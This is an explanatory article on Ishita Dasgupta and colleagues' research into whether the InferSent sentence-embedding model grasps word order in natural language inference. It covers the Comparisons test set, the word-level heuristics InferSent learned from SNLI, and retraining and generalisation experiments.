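# Ishita Dasgupta on compositionality and heuristics in sentence embeddings and natural language inference models

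## The two papers, the inference task and the model tested

InferSent is a neural network from 2017 that turns an English sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers meant to represent the sentence's meaning. In tests by the cognitive scientist Ishita Dasgupta and her co-authors, it labelled about 85% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly, but only about half of the pairs in which word order determines the answer. A model that ignores word order could do as well on those pairs. InferSent had learned rules about individual words that worked in its training data, and it learned the correct rule only partly after retraining.

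The work appears in two papers. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new test set of comparison sentences, the Comparisons dataset, and reported a first attempt at retraining. The paper was presented at that year's conference of the Cognitive Science Society. Dasgupta's co-authors were Demi Guo and Samuel Gershman at Harvard, and Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman at Stanford. The same group without Stuhlmüller extended the study in *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019), which kept the original experiments, added tests of how far the retrained model could apply its new rule, and compared the model's failures with lapses in human reasoning. The journal version (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2020) came out in *Cognitive Science* that December.

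After a degree in engineering physics at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, Dasgupta earned a doctorate in Harvard's physics department, working in Gershman's Computational Cognitive Neuroscience Lab. She was then a postdoctoral researcher with Tom Griffiths at Princeton, and is now a research scientist at DeepMind in New York. A computer scientist at Adobe Research has the same name, and some author lists, such as ML Anthology's *Dasgupta, Ishita*, mix the two women's papers.

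### The inference task and its data

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels for how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The three examples below come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) and share the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Meaning | Hypothesis |
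|---|---|---|
| Entailment | If the premise is true, so is the hypothesis | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral | The hypothesis may be true or false | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction | If the premise is true, the hypothesis is false | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI because the existing collections were too small to train a neural network. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 550,152 training pairs, plus 10,000 each for development and testing. Since each worker wrote one sentence of each kind, the three labels are almost equally common, and random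 guessing scores about 33%. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

The captions also make clear that the two sentences are about the same thing, which was ambiguous in earlier datasets. Suppose the premise is that a boat sank in the Pacific and the hypothesis is that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if they are about the same boat and are neutral if they are about different ones. In SNLI, both sentences describe the same photograph, so a hypothesis that the pets are on the couch contradicts a premise that the dogs are in the field.

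Workers could write whatever they liked, which made the sentences varied but, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, also let unplanned regularities into the data. Someone who has to invent hundreds of false captions will tend to do it in a few convenient ways, and a network trained on the results can learn those patterns as well as what the sentences mean.

### How InferSent reaches a label

Many language systems start from word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar lists. A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence in the same way. It is harder to produce because there are far more possible sentences than words, and most of them have never occurred before. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference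 Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) at Facebook AI Research proposed training a network on NLI and using the sentence embeddings it learns. They reasoned that a network can judge entailment well only if its embeddings capture much of what the sentences mean. The resulting model, InferSent, works in five steps.

1. It looks up each word of the premise in GloVe, a ready-made set of word embeddings with 300 numbers per word. Training leaves these numbers as they are.
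2. Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one from left to right and the other from right to left. They are of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory), which takes in one word at a time and carries forward a running record of what it has read. At each word *t* the two outputs, joined end to end, form a vector *h*ₜ of 4,096 numbers.
3. A step called max pooling reduces these vectors to one. For each of the 4,096 positions it keeps the largest value that occurs at any word: *u*ᵢ = maxₜ *h*ₜ,ᵢ. The vector *u* is the embedding of the premise.
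4. The same encoder turns the hypothesis into a vector *v*. InferSent then puts four things side by side: *u*, *v*, the absolute difference |*u* − *v*| and the product *u* \* *v*, the last two taken number by number. That makes 16,384 numbers.
5. A small classifier, with one hidden layer of 512 units, converts them into a probability for each of the three labels.

The encoder and classifier learn together from the labelled pairs. Word order can affect the outcome only through step 2, where each LSTM output depends on what came before it. Max pooling keeps the size of a value but not its position in the sentence. The embedding can therefore carry information about order, but the design doesn't force the network to learn any. When Conneau and colleagues looked at which words supplied the maximum values in step 3, they found that an untrained network drew on all parts of the sentence fairly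 evenly, while the trained one concentrated on a few words that carried most of the meaning.

In the later of their two papers, Dasgupta and colleagues mistakenly describe the InferSent encoder as a stack of recurrent and convolutional layers. It is a bidirectional LSTM with max pooling. Conneau and colleagues chose it from seven encoders because it scored 84.5% on the SNLI test set and was also the best on other tasks. The convolutional encoder they tested scored 83.4% on SNLI. Dasgupta's group trained their own copy by the published procedure and got 84.84%, close enough to treat it as the same model.

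Dasgupta and her colleagues chose InferSent for its reputation. Conneau and colleagues had tried its embeddings on twelve further tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and matching captions to images, and on most of them it beat SkipThought, the leading method until then. InferSent trained on 570,000 sentence pairs in less than a day, whereas SkipThought used 64 million sentences and its best version took a month. If any sentence embedding of the time captured how words combine, InferSent was a good candidate. But Conneau and colleagues also warned that neural networks are very good at capturing the biases of the task they train on, and that some of their encoders seemed to have adapted too closely to SNLI.

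### The bag-of-words baseline

A bag-of-words model receives the words of a sentence without their order, so comparing it with another model can show what the other model gains from word order. Dasgupta and colleagues built a bag-of-words model by averaging the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence and training a classifier on the averages. It scored 53.99% on the SNLI test set, 31 points below InferSent.

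That gap overstates InferSent's advantage. Dasgupta and colleagues call their figure comparable to the bag-of-words result in Conneau and colleagues' paper, but that paper reports bag-of-words scores only for tasks other than SNLI. Bowman and colleagues report 75.3% on SNLI for a model that adds up the word vectors of each sentence, which discards word order just as averaging does. Unlike the averaging model, theirs could adjust the word vectors during training and passed them through a learned layer before adding them. InferSent's lead over this stronger baseline is less than 10 points, and some of that may come from its larger size. A system can therefore get three quarters of the SNLI answers right without any information about who did what to whom.

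Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a score above a bag-of-words baseline doesn't prove that a model has learned how words combine, although researchers often took it as proof. Their own number understates the problem. Averaging blurs the individual words as well as losing their order, so a model can beat the baseline simply by preserving more information about the words. They concluded that one needs test sentences that a model cannot get right from word-level information alone, however well it uses that information.

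In 2015, Bowman and colleagues noticed that every model they examined, including an LSTM, wrongly chose entailment for a premise in which a German shepherd bites a man and the hypothesis "A man bit a dog". Their error analysis gave only single examples like this one, and nobody had yet measured how general the failure was.

### Compositionality and systematicity

Comparisons make the difficulty easy to isolate. "Anne is more cheerful than Bob" entails "Bob is less cheerful than Anne" and contradicts "Anne is less cheerful than Bob". The two hypotheses consist of the same six words, so a bag-of-words model must give them the same label and get at least one wrong. A person needs only the rule that if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X, which holds for any X, Y and Z.

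Compositionality is the property of language by which a sentence's meaning depends on its words and how they are put together. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the term has many senses and use it in a demanding one, to mean an abstract understanding of how words combine that carries over to words and phrases the learner has never met. In the later paper they mostly speak of systematicity, the ability to apply a rule to any suitable words, including new ones. For example, someone who learns a new adjective in one sentence can use it at once in countless others. A machine might handle word order perfectly for the names and adjectives in its training data but fail when the same rule has to cover a new name.

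Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can be systematic. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A mind that builds thoughts out of reusable parts, as a grammar builds sentences, has this ability automatically. They argued that a neural network might acquire it but could just as well learn one sentence and not the other, so networks do not explain why human thought is systematic. Later experiments, mostly with small artificial systems, supported their criticism. Dasgupta and colleagues accept those results but find them incomplete, because they establish that a network lacks systematicity but largely leave out what it has learned instead. Their own work addresses that second question with a model that was in real use.

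### Errors and the environment that produced them

Their approach to the question comes from psychology. In her Harvard dissertation, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, Dasgupta (2019) argues that people handle hard probability problems by reusing earlier reasoning. This saves effort when new problems resemble old ones but leads to predictable mistakes when they don't.

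In one of the experiments, participants saw a coloured ball from one of two urns and estimated which urn it had come from. They had two clues, the odds that a wheel of fortune would select each urn and the mix of colours inside the urns. During practice, the wheel was informative and the colours nearly useless for one group, while the second group had the reverse. Both groups then faced the same kinds of problem. In a statistical analysis where perfect reasoning would give each clue a weight of 1, the first group gave the wheel 0.88 and the colours 0.70, while the second gave them 0.78 and 0.92. Each group relied more on the clue that had been informative in practice, so its errors showed which kind of practice it had had.

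Ecological rationality is the idea that such habits suit the environment in which they formed. It goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik in the 1940s and to Herbert Simon, who compared human reasoning to scissors whose two blades are the mind's limited capacity and the structure of the environment. Gerd Gigerenzer later applied the idea to many heuristics, or simple rules of thumb. A heuristic is ecologically valid if it is a good guide in the environment where the learner acquired it, even if it would fail elsewhere. InferSent's environment is SNLI, its training data. If a word-level rule explains InferSent's mistakes on comparisons, one can check whether training would have reinforced the rule by counting how often it gives the right label in SNLI.

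The parallel between InferSent and people is only partial. In Simon's scissors metaphor, the two blades are the environment and the mind's limits, and people use shortcuts partly because full reasoning takes too much time and effort. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that InferSent is large enough, in theory, to represent the correct rules. They attribute its shortcuts to the training data, where simple rules already accounted for so many of the labels that a more complex rule could add little. They therefore draw mainly on the part of ecological rationality that concerns the environment.

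Dasgupta argues that researchers in both psychology and machine learning have paid too little attention to the environment a system learns from. Psychologists have concentrated on what goes on inside the mind. Machine-learning researchers measure progress by scores on standard datasets whose contents few of them examine, so it is often unclear what a good score means. Her example is an image classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow behind them. It does well as long as the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, but it has not learned what a wolf is. The neglect is also a missed opportunity, since engineers fully control what a machine trains on and could design the data to teach what they want.

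In the later paper, Dasgupta and colleagues warn that a network is less dependable when nobody knows what its representations contain or how it reaches its decisions, and that it is risky to deploy in sensitive domains or in ones where conditions vary greatly. They did not study any such deployment. Their evidence comes from sentences about who is more cheerful than whom, where a wrong answer harms no one and the cause of the error is comparatively easy to find.

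## The comparison test and the word-level rules behind its results

Dasgupta and colleagues needed sentence pairs whose label changes when only the word order changes. Comparisons suited this purpose because a program can fill the pattern "X is more Y than Z" with any two noun phrases and any adjective. The Comparisons dataset has three types of pair, with 14,670 pairs of each. The examples below share the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man."

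| Type | Difference from the premise | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Word order at most | "The woman is more cheerful than the man" | "The man is more cheerful than the woman" |
| More-less | "Less" replaces "more" (or the reverse) | "The man is less cheerful than the woman" | "The woman is less cheerful than the man" |
| Not | "Not" is added | "The man is not more cheerful than the woman" | "The woman is not more cheerful than the man" |

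Half of the pairs of each type are entailments and half are contradictions. Neutral is never the right answer.

The group kept the test's vocabulary close to that of SNLI, InferSent's training data. Only a few words, such as "not", "than", "more" and "less", differ in frequency by more than 1%, and all of them occur in SNLI, so unknown words cannot explain a poor score. The model might still score poorly because the kind of sentence is unfamiliar, since SNLI's photo captions usually describe a scene and seldom compare two people.

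### The 50% ceiling

The two more-less hypotheses in the table contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model has to give both pairs the same label. If it answers "entailment", it is right about one pair and wrong about the other, and the same goes for "contradiction". If it answers "neutral", it is wrong about both. However much such a model knows about individual words, it cannot score above 50%, and only neutral answers can take it below 50%. If *N* is the percentage of pairs that it labels neutral, then

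accuracy = (100 − *N*) / 2.

The bag-of-words model that Dasgupta and colleagues trained on SNLI scored 30.24% on the more-less pairs, which is worse than random guessing among three labels. By the formula, it must have answered "neutral" for about 39.5% of them. Another model that ignores word order could have scored 50% by never answering "neutral", so this one lost the difference by interpreting individual words poorly.

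This illustrates the group's objection to bag-of-words baselines. A new model that scored 45% on the more-less pairs would have beaten the baseline by 15 points, and many researchers would have credited the gain to word order, even though the model might only have given fewer neutral answers. On this dataset, only a score above 50% is evidence that a model uses word order correctly, whatever the baseline scores.

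### InferSent's scores and errors

InferSent can represent word order, but it scored about the same as a model that cannot.

| Type | Bag-of-words model | InferSent | InferSent's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 50.00% | 50.37% | Entailment, for almost all pairs |
| More-less | 30.24% | 50.35% | Contradiction, for almost all pairs |
| Not | 48.98% | 45.24% | Contradiction, for most pairs |

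On the more-less pairs, InferSent scores 20 points higher than the bag-of-words model, but only a third of a point above the highest score possible for a model that ignores word order.

The failure on the same-type pairs is remarkable because those pairs look easy. The entailed hypothesis repeats the premise word for word, so InferSent computes identical embeddings for the two sentences, and the difference between them is exactly zero. To spot the contradictions, it only had to respond to nonzero differences. If InferSent labelled all the repeated sentences correctly, its score of 50.37% means that it recognised only 0.74% of the reversed ones as contradictions, or about 54 out of 7,335.

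InferSent gave nearly the same answer to every pair of a given type, and the answer changed with the type, whereas random guessing would have spread its answers over all three labels. Dasgupta and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was applying rules. They looked for each rule in the feature that sets one type of pair apart from the others, then checked whether the rule was ecologically valid in SNLI, meaning that it tended to predict the correct label there.

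### The overlap heuristic

In same-type pairs, the premise and hypothesis contain exactly the same words. InferSent labelled nearly all of these pairs as entailments, so the researchers proposed an overlap heuristic, in which a high proportion of shared words affects the label regardless of word order. To test this against the training data, they ranked all SNLI pairs by the number of overlapping words divided by the total number of words, and counted the labels near the top.

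| SNLI pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 with most overlap | 39.5% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| 1,000 with most overlap | 50.8% | 40.7% | 8.5% |

The group's wording of its conclusion became more careful over time. In 2018, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote that InferSent may have learned that high overlap predicts entailment. In a conference talk that July, *Evaluating compositionality in sentences embeddings*, Dasgupta (2018) said instead that overlap disfavours contradiction, and the 2020 paper uses the same wording. The table supports the later wording, because contradictions become rare as overlap rises, while neutral pairs and entailments both become more common. Even among the top 1,000 pairs, only about half are entailments.

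But the careful version explains less, because a rule against contradiction leaves both entailment and neutral open, whereas InferSent chose entailment almost every time. A separate count by Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, helps explain this preference. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Because the three labels are equally common, about 96% of the hypotheses with no new words are entailments. This is probably because a crowd worker who needs a true caption can delete words from the one on the screen.

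The two counts differ because the group's formula appears to divide by the words of both sentences, so a short hypothesis taken entirely from a long premise ranks low even though it has no new words. The hypotheses in same-type pairs have no new words either, so the count by Gururangan and colleagues fits them better, and for these pairs the bolder wording of 2018 seems right. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (Talman and colleagues, 2018) adds a little support from another inference dataset, MultiNLI, though its sample of 26 pairs with high word overlap is too small to prove much. On those pairs, InferSent got 95.2% of the entailments right, 41.7% of the contradictions and none of the neutral pairs.

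Overlap is also high in the other two types of comparison. In the more-less example, seven of the hypothesis's eight words come from the premise, and in the "not" example eight of nine do. InferSent nevertheless called most of these pairs contradictions, so something must have outweighed the overlap. A later experiment suggests that one new word may be enough to stop a model from applying the overlap rule. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, grouped SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, and tested two newer language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each group. When the share was 100%, BERT got 99.7% of the entailments right but only 13.3% of the other pairs. When the share was at least 80% but below 100%, the figures were 92.9% and 83.0%. RoBERTa showed the same sudden change. Both models differ from InferSent and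 had trained on MultiNLI, so the comparison is indirect, but a similar effect in InferSent would explain why it treated the same-type pairs so differently from the rest.

### The antonym heuristic

In each more-less pair, one sentence has "more" where the other has "less". InferSent labelled nearly all of these pairs as contradictions, including the half that are entailments. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore proposed that InferSent follows an antonym heuristic and tends to answer "contradiction" when the two sentences contain words of opposite meaning, whatever the other words and their order. Crowd workers often wrote false captions by using a word opposite in meaning to one in the premise. For a premise about a man in a white t-shirt, one wrote "A man is wearing a black t-shirt."

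To count such cases, the researchers used WordNet, an electronic dictionary that links words to their synonyms and antonyms. For each word in one sentence, they looked up its synonyms and the antonyms of those synonyms, then checked whether any of these antonyms occurred in the other sentence. Of the SNLI pairs with an antonym, 61.2% are contradictions and 18.0% are entailments. Antonyms occur in 12.2% of all contradictions but only 3.5% of entailments. Most contradictions therefore contain no antonym, but "contradiction" is a good guess for a pair that has one.

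The evidence looks weaker among pairs with high overlap, which resemble the comparisons more closely. Of the high-overlap pairs with an antonym, 28.9% are contradictions and 34.3% are entailments, which leaves 36.8% neutral. A model that predicted "contradiction" for every pair with an antonym would usually be wrong in this part of SNLI. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the share of contradictions is low because contradictions of any kind are rare among high-overlap pairs. If so, an antonym could still make a contradiction much more likely.

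Whether this explanation works depends on how rare contradictions were in the subset they used. They give its size as the 10,000 pairs with most overlap, where 24.8% of all pairs are contradictions. A rise from 24.8% to 28.9% would be slight, and the heuristic would have little support. But the published percentages do not fit a subset of that size, as one can check with Bayes' rule. Write C for contradiction, E for entailment and A for the presence of an antonym. The rule states that

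P(C | A) / P(E | A) = [P(A | C) / P(A | E)] × [P(C) / P(E)].

The ratio on the left is 28.9 / 34.3, or 0.84. According to the group's table, 43.5% of high-overlap contradictions and 8.7% of high-overlap entailments contain an antonym, so the first ratio on the right is 5. The last ratio, of contradictions to entailments in the whole subset, must then be 0.84 / 5, or about 0.17. This ratio is 24.8 / 39.5, or 0.63, among the top 10,000 pairs and 8.5 / 50.8, or 0.17, among the top 1,000.

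The researchers almost certainly used the top 1,000 pairs for the antonym table, a conclusion that the pair counts also support. The top 1,000 contain 85 contradictions and 508 entailments. If 37 of those contradictions and 44 of those entailments have an antonym, out of 128 pairs with an antonym in all, the results match the published percentages to within a tenth of a point. Dasgupta and colleagues did not state the size of this subset in the 2018 paper, and the wrong figure seems to have first appeared in the later version. Anyone could check by rerunning the count with their public analysis code, *Codebase for Dasgupta et al. 2018*.

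The correction strengthens the group's explanation, which requires antonyms to be a strong sign of contradiction even where contradictions are rare. In the top 1,000 pairs, an antonym more than triples the share of contradictions, from 8.5% to 28.9%, whereas in SNLI as a whole it less than doubles the share, from 33.3% to 61.2%. But 28.9% is still a minority, and InferSent labeled nearly every more-less pair a contradiction. It seems to have applied a rule that works across SNLI as a whole without adjusting for how rare contradictions are at such high overlap.

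Whether the rule covers antonyms in general is less certain, because the Comparisons dataset contains only one contrasting pair of words, "more" and "less". *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) provides a test set with many more pairs, in sentences that differ by at most one word from sentences in the SNLI training data. Talman and colleagues tested their own SNLI-trained copy of InferSent on it. The model scored 51.6% on one group of antonym pairs and 63.7% on another, while a simple baseline that looked words up in WordNet scored about 95% on both. A model with a general rule that antonyms mean contradiction should have done much better than InferSent did. InferSent reached 90.6% on pairs that differ in a colour, like the white and black t-shirts. It had probably learned that particular contrasts signal a contradiction,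 some far more reliably than others, and "more" and "less" appear to be among the reliable ones.

### The negation heuristic

InferSent also tended to label the "not" pairs "contradiction", although half of them are entailments. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to a negation heuristic, a tendency to choose "contradiction" when only one of the sentences contains a negation. Adding "not" is an easy way to make a caption false, as in an SNLI pair where the premise has men smiling at a camera and the contradictory hypothesis is "The man is not smiling."

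The researchers searched SNLI for pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't", and found that 58.4% of them are contradictions and 20.0% entailments, nearly the same proportions as for antonyms. This count is not an exact test of the heuristic, since it includes pairs in which both sentences have a negation. Gururangan and colleagues independently found that words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction in SNLI.

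Negations are rare in SNLI, occurring in 3.3% of contradictions and 1.1% of entailments, so a model that used this rule alone would gain little on the SNLI test. Still, 3.3% of the contradictions is about 6,000 training pairs, which gives a network many examples from which to learn the association.

Unlike the antonym rule, the negation rule holds at high overlap without any correction. Among the 10,000 pairs with the most overlap, contradictions make up 60.0% of the pairs with a negation but only 24.8% of the whole subset. The percentages in this table do fit a subset of 10,000, but they imply that only about 54 of those pairs contain a negation, so the 60.0% is a rough estimate.

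### How strong the evidence is

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the three heuristics explain most of the pattern in InferSent's answers. They base this on its errors on the comparisons and the label counts in SNLI. The errors alone would be weak support, because the researchers worked out the rules from those same errors and did not go on to predict InferSent's answers to other kinds of sentence. The SNLI counts provide separate evidence because they show that a network would have gained from learning such rules. Each rule also favours the label that InferSent overused.

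However, a correlation in the training data does not prove that InferSent learned its rule from that correlation. The dataset has many regularities, and InferSent may have learned narrower ones than the three the group named, as its uneven results on antonyms suggest. The group ran a more direct test by adding comparisons to the training data and retraining InferSent to see whether the errors disappeared.

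The heuristics also don't account for one small effect. If InferSent used only the words, it would treat the two halves of each type alike, as the bag-of-words model does. But in 2018, Dasgupta and colleagues reported a statistically clear difference on the "not" pairs, where InferSent labeled true contradictions as entailments slightly more often than it did true entailments. InferSent was therefore sensitive to word order, but this sensitivity made its answers worse. Given its score of 45.24%, the gap between the two rates was at most 9.5 percentage points, since a larger gap would have lowered the score further.

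The researchers tentatively suggested that InferSent uses another heuristic, in which a change in word order counts against entailment when words like "more" and "less" are present. In the "not" pairs, the true entailments reverse the woman and the man, so this rule would produce the observed errors. In the same-type pairs, the reversed sentences are contradictions, so the rule would give the right answers for the wrong reason. But the rule doesn't fit the more-less pairs, where the entailments are again the reversed sentences. It should have pulled InferSent's score below 50%, but the score was 50.35%, which is possible only if InferSent chose "entailment" slightly more often for the reversed sentences than for the others. The researchers left the effect of word order to later work because words can be reordered in too many ways to test them all.

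## Retraining the model, and how far the learned rule carries

If InferSent learned its word-level rules from SNLI, training it on data where those rules fail should change its answers. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues split the Comparisons dataset into about 40,000 pairs for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The training set is 7% the size of SNLI, and no pair appears in more than one set.

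### Fine-tuning and joint training

The researchers first fine-tuned the already trained InferSent on comparisons alone. They then trained a network from scratch on SNLI and the comparisons, mixed at random. The later paper calls this second model augmented InferSent.

| Model | Comparisons test | SNLI test |
|---|---|---|
| Original InferSent | 45.36% | 84.84% |
| Fine-tuned on comparisons | 99.8% | 56.37% |
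| Trained from scratch on both | 100% | 84.96% |

Both papers report 100% for the jointly trained model in their tables but 99.55% in the text. On 2,000 test pairs, the difference is nine answers, too few to matter.

Fine-tuning taught InferSent the comparisons, but the model lost much of what it had learned from SNLI. The researchers attribute the loss to overfitting, meaning that the network adapted too closely to the new data. Part of the loss may be due to the lack of neutral pairs in the comparison data. Further training on these pairs alone would discourage neutral answers, and a model that never answers "neutral" cannot score above about 67% on SNLI.

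Joint training avoided the loss, and the SNLI score barely moved. The network design and training procedure were the same as for the original InferSent, so the original model had not failed for lack of capacity. In 2018 Dasgupta and colleagues attributed the failure to "the poverty and biases of the training data" rather than to the architecture.

That is right about what the architecture can learn, but the architecture may still influence what a network learns from SNLI alone. A network with different built-in tendencies might have learned more about word order from the same captions. The group left tests of other sentence-embedding models to future work.

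A perfect score on these test pairs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the pairs combine words in new ways but use only words and sentence patterns that occurred in training. The label of any pair depends only on whether the two noun phrases have swapped places and whether a word has changed ("less" for "more" or the reverse, or an added "not").

| | No word changed | "More"/"less" switched, or "not" added |
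|---|---|---|
| Same order | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Swapped order | Contradiction | Entailment |

A network that had learned only this grid would score 100%. Applying the grid requires word order but not the meaning of a comparison. Given "The woman is as cheerful as the man", a network using the grid would wrongly label "The man is as cheerful as the woman" a contradiction. The 2018 paper leaves open whether the added training helps with other sentences that depend on word order.

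### New words and longer phrases

For the 2020 paper, Dasgupta and colleagues kept the sentence patterns and replaced the noun phrases with three kinds that the model had not been trained on. Unseen nouns had a GloVe vector but occurred in neither training set. Made-up words had 300 random numbers in place of a GloVe vector. Long noun phrases were like "the grumpy man in front of us", whereas the training phrases were as short as "the man". Each test had 1,000 items for each of the three comparison types.

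| Noun phrases in the test | Augmented InferSent | Original InferSent |
|---|---|---|
| Long noun phrases | 84.9% | 49.1% |
| Made-up words | 83.2% | 48.0% |
| Unseen nouns | 82.0% | 47.9% |

The augmented model's three scores are all far above 50%, the ceiling for word-level rules, but also far below 100%. If a model applied the correct rule to some pairs and guessed between the two labels for the rest, a score of 82% would mean it applied the rule to 64% of the pairs. A person who has grasped the rule applies it to all of them. The researchers call the learned rule partially abstract, which seems fair.

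They introduce these tests with an invented adjective, "boffy". A person who hears that Anne is more boffy than Bob knows at once that Bob is less boffy than Anne. But they replaced only the noun phrases in their tests and took every adjective from SNLI, so the tests don't show how the model would handle "boffy".

In her July 2018 talk, Dasgupta had reported an earlier version of the experiment that varied the length of the noun phrases in training. A model trained on comparisons with short phrases scored 91.1% on long ones, while training on long phrases gave 74.5% on short ones. Training on both lengths gave 100% on each but barely improved accuracy on unfamiliar words, which was 83.7%, compared with 82.0% after training on short phrases alone. Varying the length of the phrases was evidently not enough to make the learned rule fully general.

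### Adjectives in place of nouns

The group then put adjectives where nouns should be, as in "The punctual is more cheerful than the man". These adjectives appeared in the model's SNLI training data, but never in that position. Augmented InferSent scored 49.3%, hardly better than the original model's 47.9%.

Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this failure as a human-like strength. People apply a rule only to words of the right category, they argue, and a sentence about "the punctual" doesn't seem to have a right answer. On this reading, the model had learned that the rule applies only to nouns.

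The model probably didn't restrict the rule to nouns, because it handled the made-up words as well as real nouns, even though they are random vectors that belong to no word class. It may have failed on the adjectives because it had already seen them in another role. The adjectives in the Y position of the comparisons also come from SNLI, so the model had probably learned to treat many of the test words as the quality on which two people are compared.

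The original reading could still be right if the model accepts anything that doesn't look like an adjective, since GloVe vectors carry some information about word class. A test with adjectives absent from the training data would have separated the two explanations. Failure on those too would suggest that word class was the cause, and a score around 80% would suggest earlier exposure.

The study had no human participants, so the comparison with people is also untested. In English, some adjectives can stand for groups of people, and anyone told that the rich are more cheerful than the poor can infer that the poor are less cheerful than the rich.

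### Phrases that occur in only one context

The last experiment in the 2020 paper isolates the effect of earlier exposure. Dasgupta and colleagues generated 920 long noun phrases and divided them at random into two groups of 460, A and B. Because the division was random, any difference in results must come from the contexts in which the phrases appeared during training. The two contexts were same-type pairs and more-less pairs.

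The researchers fine-tuned three copies of InferSent on equal numbers of pairs, half from each context. All three training sets included group A in both contexts. The first set left out group B, the second included it only in more-less pairs, and the third included it only in same-type pairs. Fine-tuning took less computation than full retraining. It lowered accuracy on SNLI, but that didn't matter here because the researchers compared the three copies only with one another.

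| Test pairs | Group B never in training | Group B only in more-less pairs | Group B only in same-type pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both contexts | 97.44% | 97.02% | 98.0% |
| Group B, more-less | 95.72% | 99.7% | 61.16% |
| Group B, same-type | 95.78% | 67.71% | 99.96% |

The important comparison is in the bottom row, where a model that had never been trained on the group B phrases labelled 95.78% of their same-type pairs correctly, while a model trained on them only in more-less pairs labelled 67.71% correctly. That prior exposure lowered accuracy by 28 points, and the middle row shows an even larger drop in the other direction. Dasgupta and colleagues call this failure context-tying and propose it as a measure of how systematic a model's representations are.

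InferSent scored 84.9% on new long phrases in the earlier tests, where the training phrases were short, but about 96% in the first column here, where it had trained on other phrases of the same form. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but InferSent seems to extend a rule to new words quite well when the sentences have a familiar form.

The grid above suggests why exposure would do harm, though the paper doesn't discuss this explanation. Swapped word order means contradiction in a same-type pair and entailment in a more-less pair, so the right label depends on both the order and whether "more" has become "less". But if a phrase occurs only in more-less pairs, the phrase alone identifies the kind of pair. The model can then learn that a swap means entailment for group B, without checking the other words. This rule always gives the right label in training but is always wrong for same-type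 pairs.

The size of the drop fits a model that relied on this cue some of the time. If it followed the phrase on a share *f* of the same-type pairs and otherwise did as well as the copy that had never met group B, its accuracy would be

(1 − *f*) × 95.78%.

A score of 67.71% corresponds to an *f* of about 29%, and the 61.16% in the middle row corresponds to 36%. In the training data, a phrase perfectly predicted its context, and the network used this. So context-tying may be another ecologically valid shortcut, like the overlap, antonym and negation rules that InferSent learned from SNLI.

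Using more-less pairs and "not" pairs as the two contexts would have tested how general the effect is. Swapped order means entailment in both, so a phrase that occurred in only one would not mislead the model about the other. A similar drop would then have shown that the model applies the rule to a phrase only in the context where that phrase occurred. Without a drop, the misleading cue would be the better explanation.

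### Belief bias and the case against relying on more data

Dasgupta and colleagues liken context-tying to belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. People hear that broccoli is more nutritious than candy far more often than the reverse. If someone says that candy is more nutritious than broccoli, it follows that broccoli is less nutritious than candy, but the inference can be harder to make because the statement is false. In both context-tying and belief bias, past experience with particular words interferes with applying a rule that should not depend on that experience.

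The researchers caution that people show this kind of interference mostly as children, or under time pressure or mental load. Many psychologists explain this by proposing that people have a fast, habitual way of thinking and a slower, deliberate one that can overrule it. InferSent has nothing like the slower one. It computes its answer in a single pass and cannot take longer over a difficult pair.

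The analogy is also loose because belief bias depends on which statements a person thinks are true. The experiment controlled which form of inference a phrase appeared in, and did not make some statements more common than their opposites. A closer analogy would be to train a model on many sentences in which broccoli beats candy and then test it on the reverse.

Because the rule InferSent learned is tied to context, the researchers warn against relying on more data as a general remedy. No training set can contain every sentence, so a model must generalise. InferSent generalises reasonably well to new words but less well to old words in new contexts, which make up most new sentences. Preventing such failures might require training the model on every word in every context, and the number of combinations would soon be unmanageable. The researchers suggest building useful assumptions into networks,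 since infants also seem to start with some, and automatically generating training examples on which the model's current shortcuts fail.

The warning is reasonable, but the experiment is an extreme case because Group B phrases never occurred in the other context. In ordinary text, most words occur in many kinds of sentence. Even a few counterexamples might have made the cue unreliable enough for the network to drop it. The researchers did not vary the proportions, and the paper lists how much augmentation is needed as an open question.

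### Belief and logic in language models

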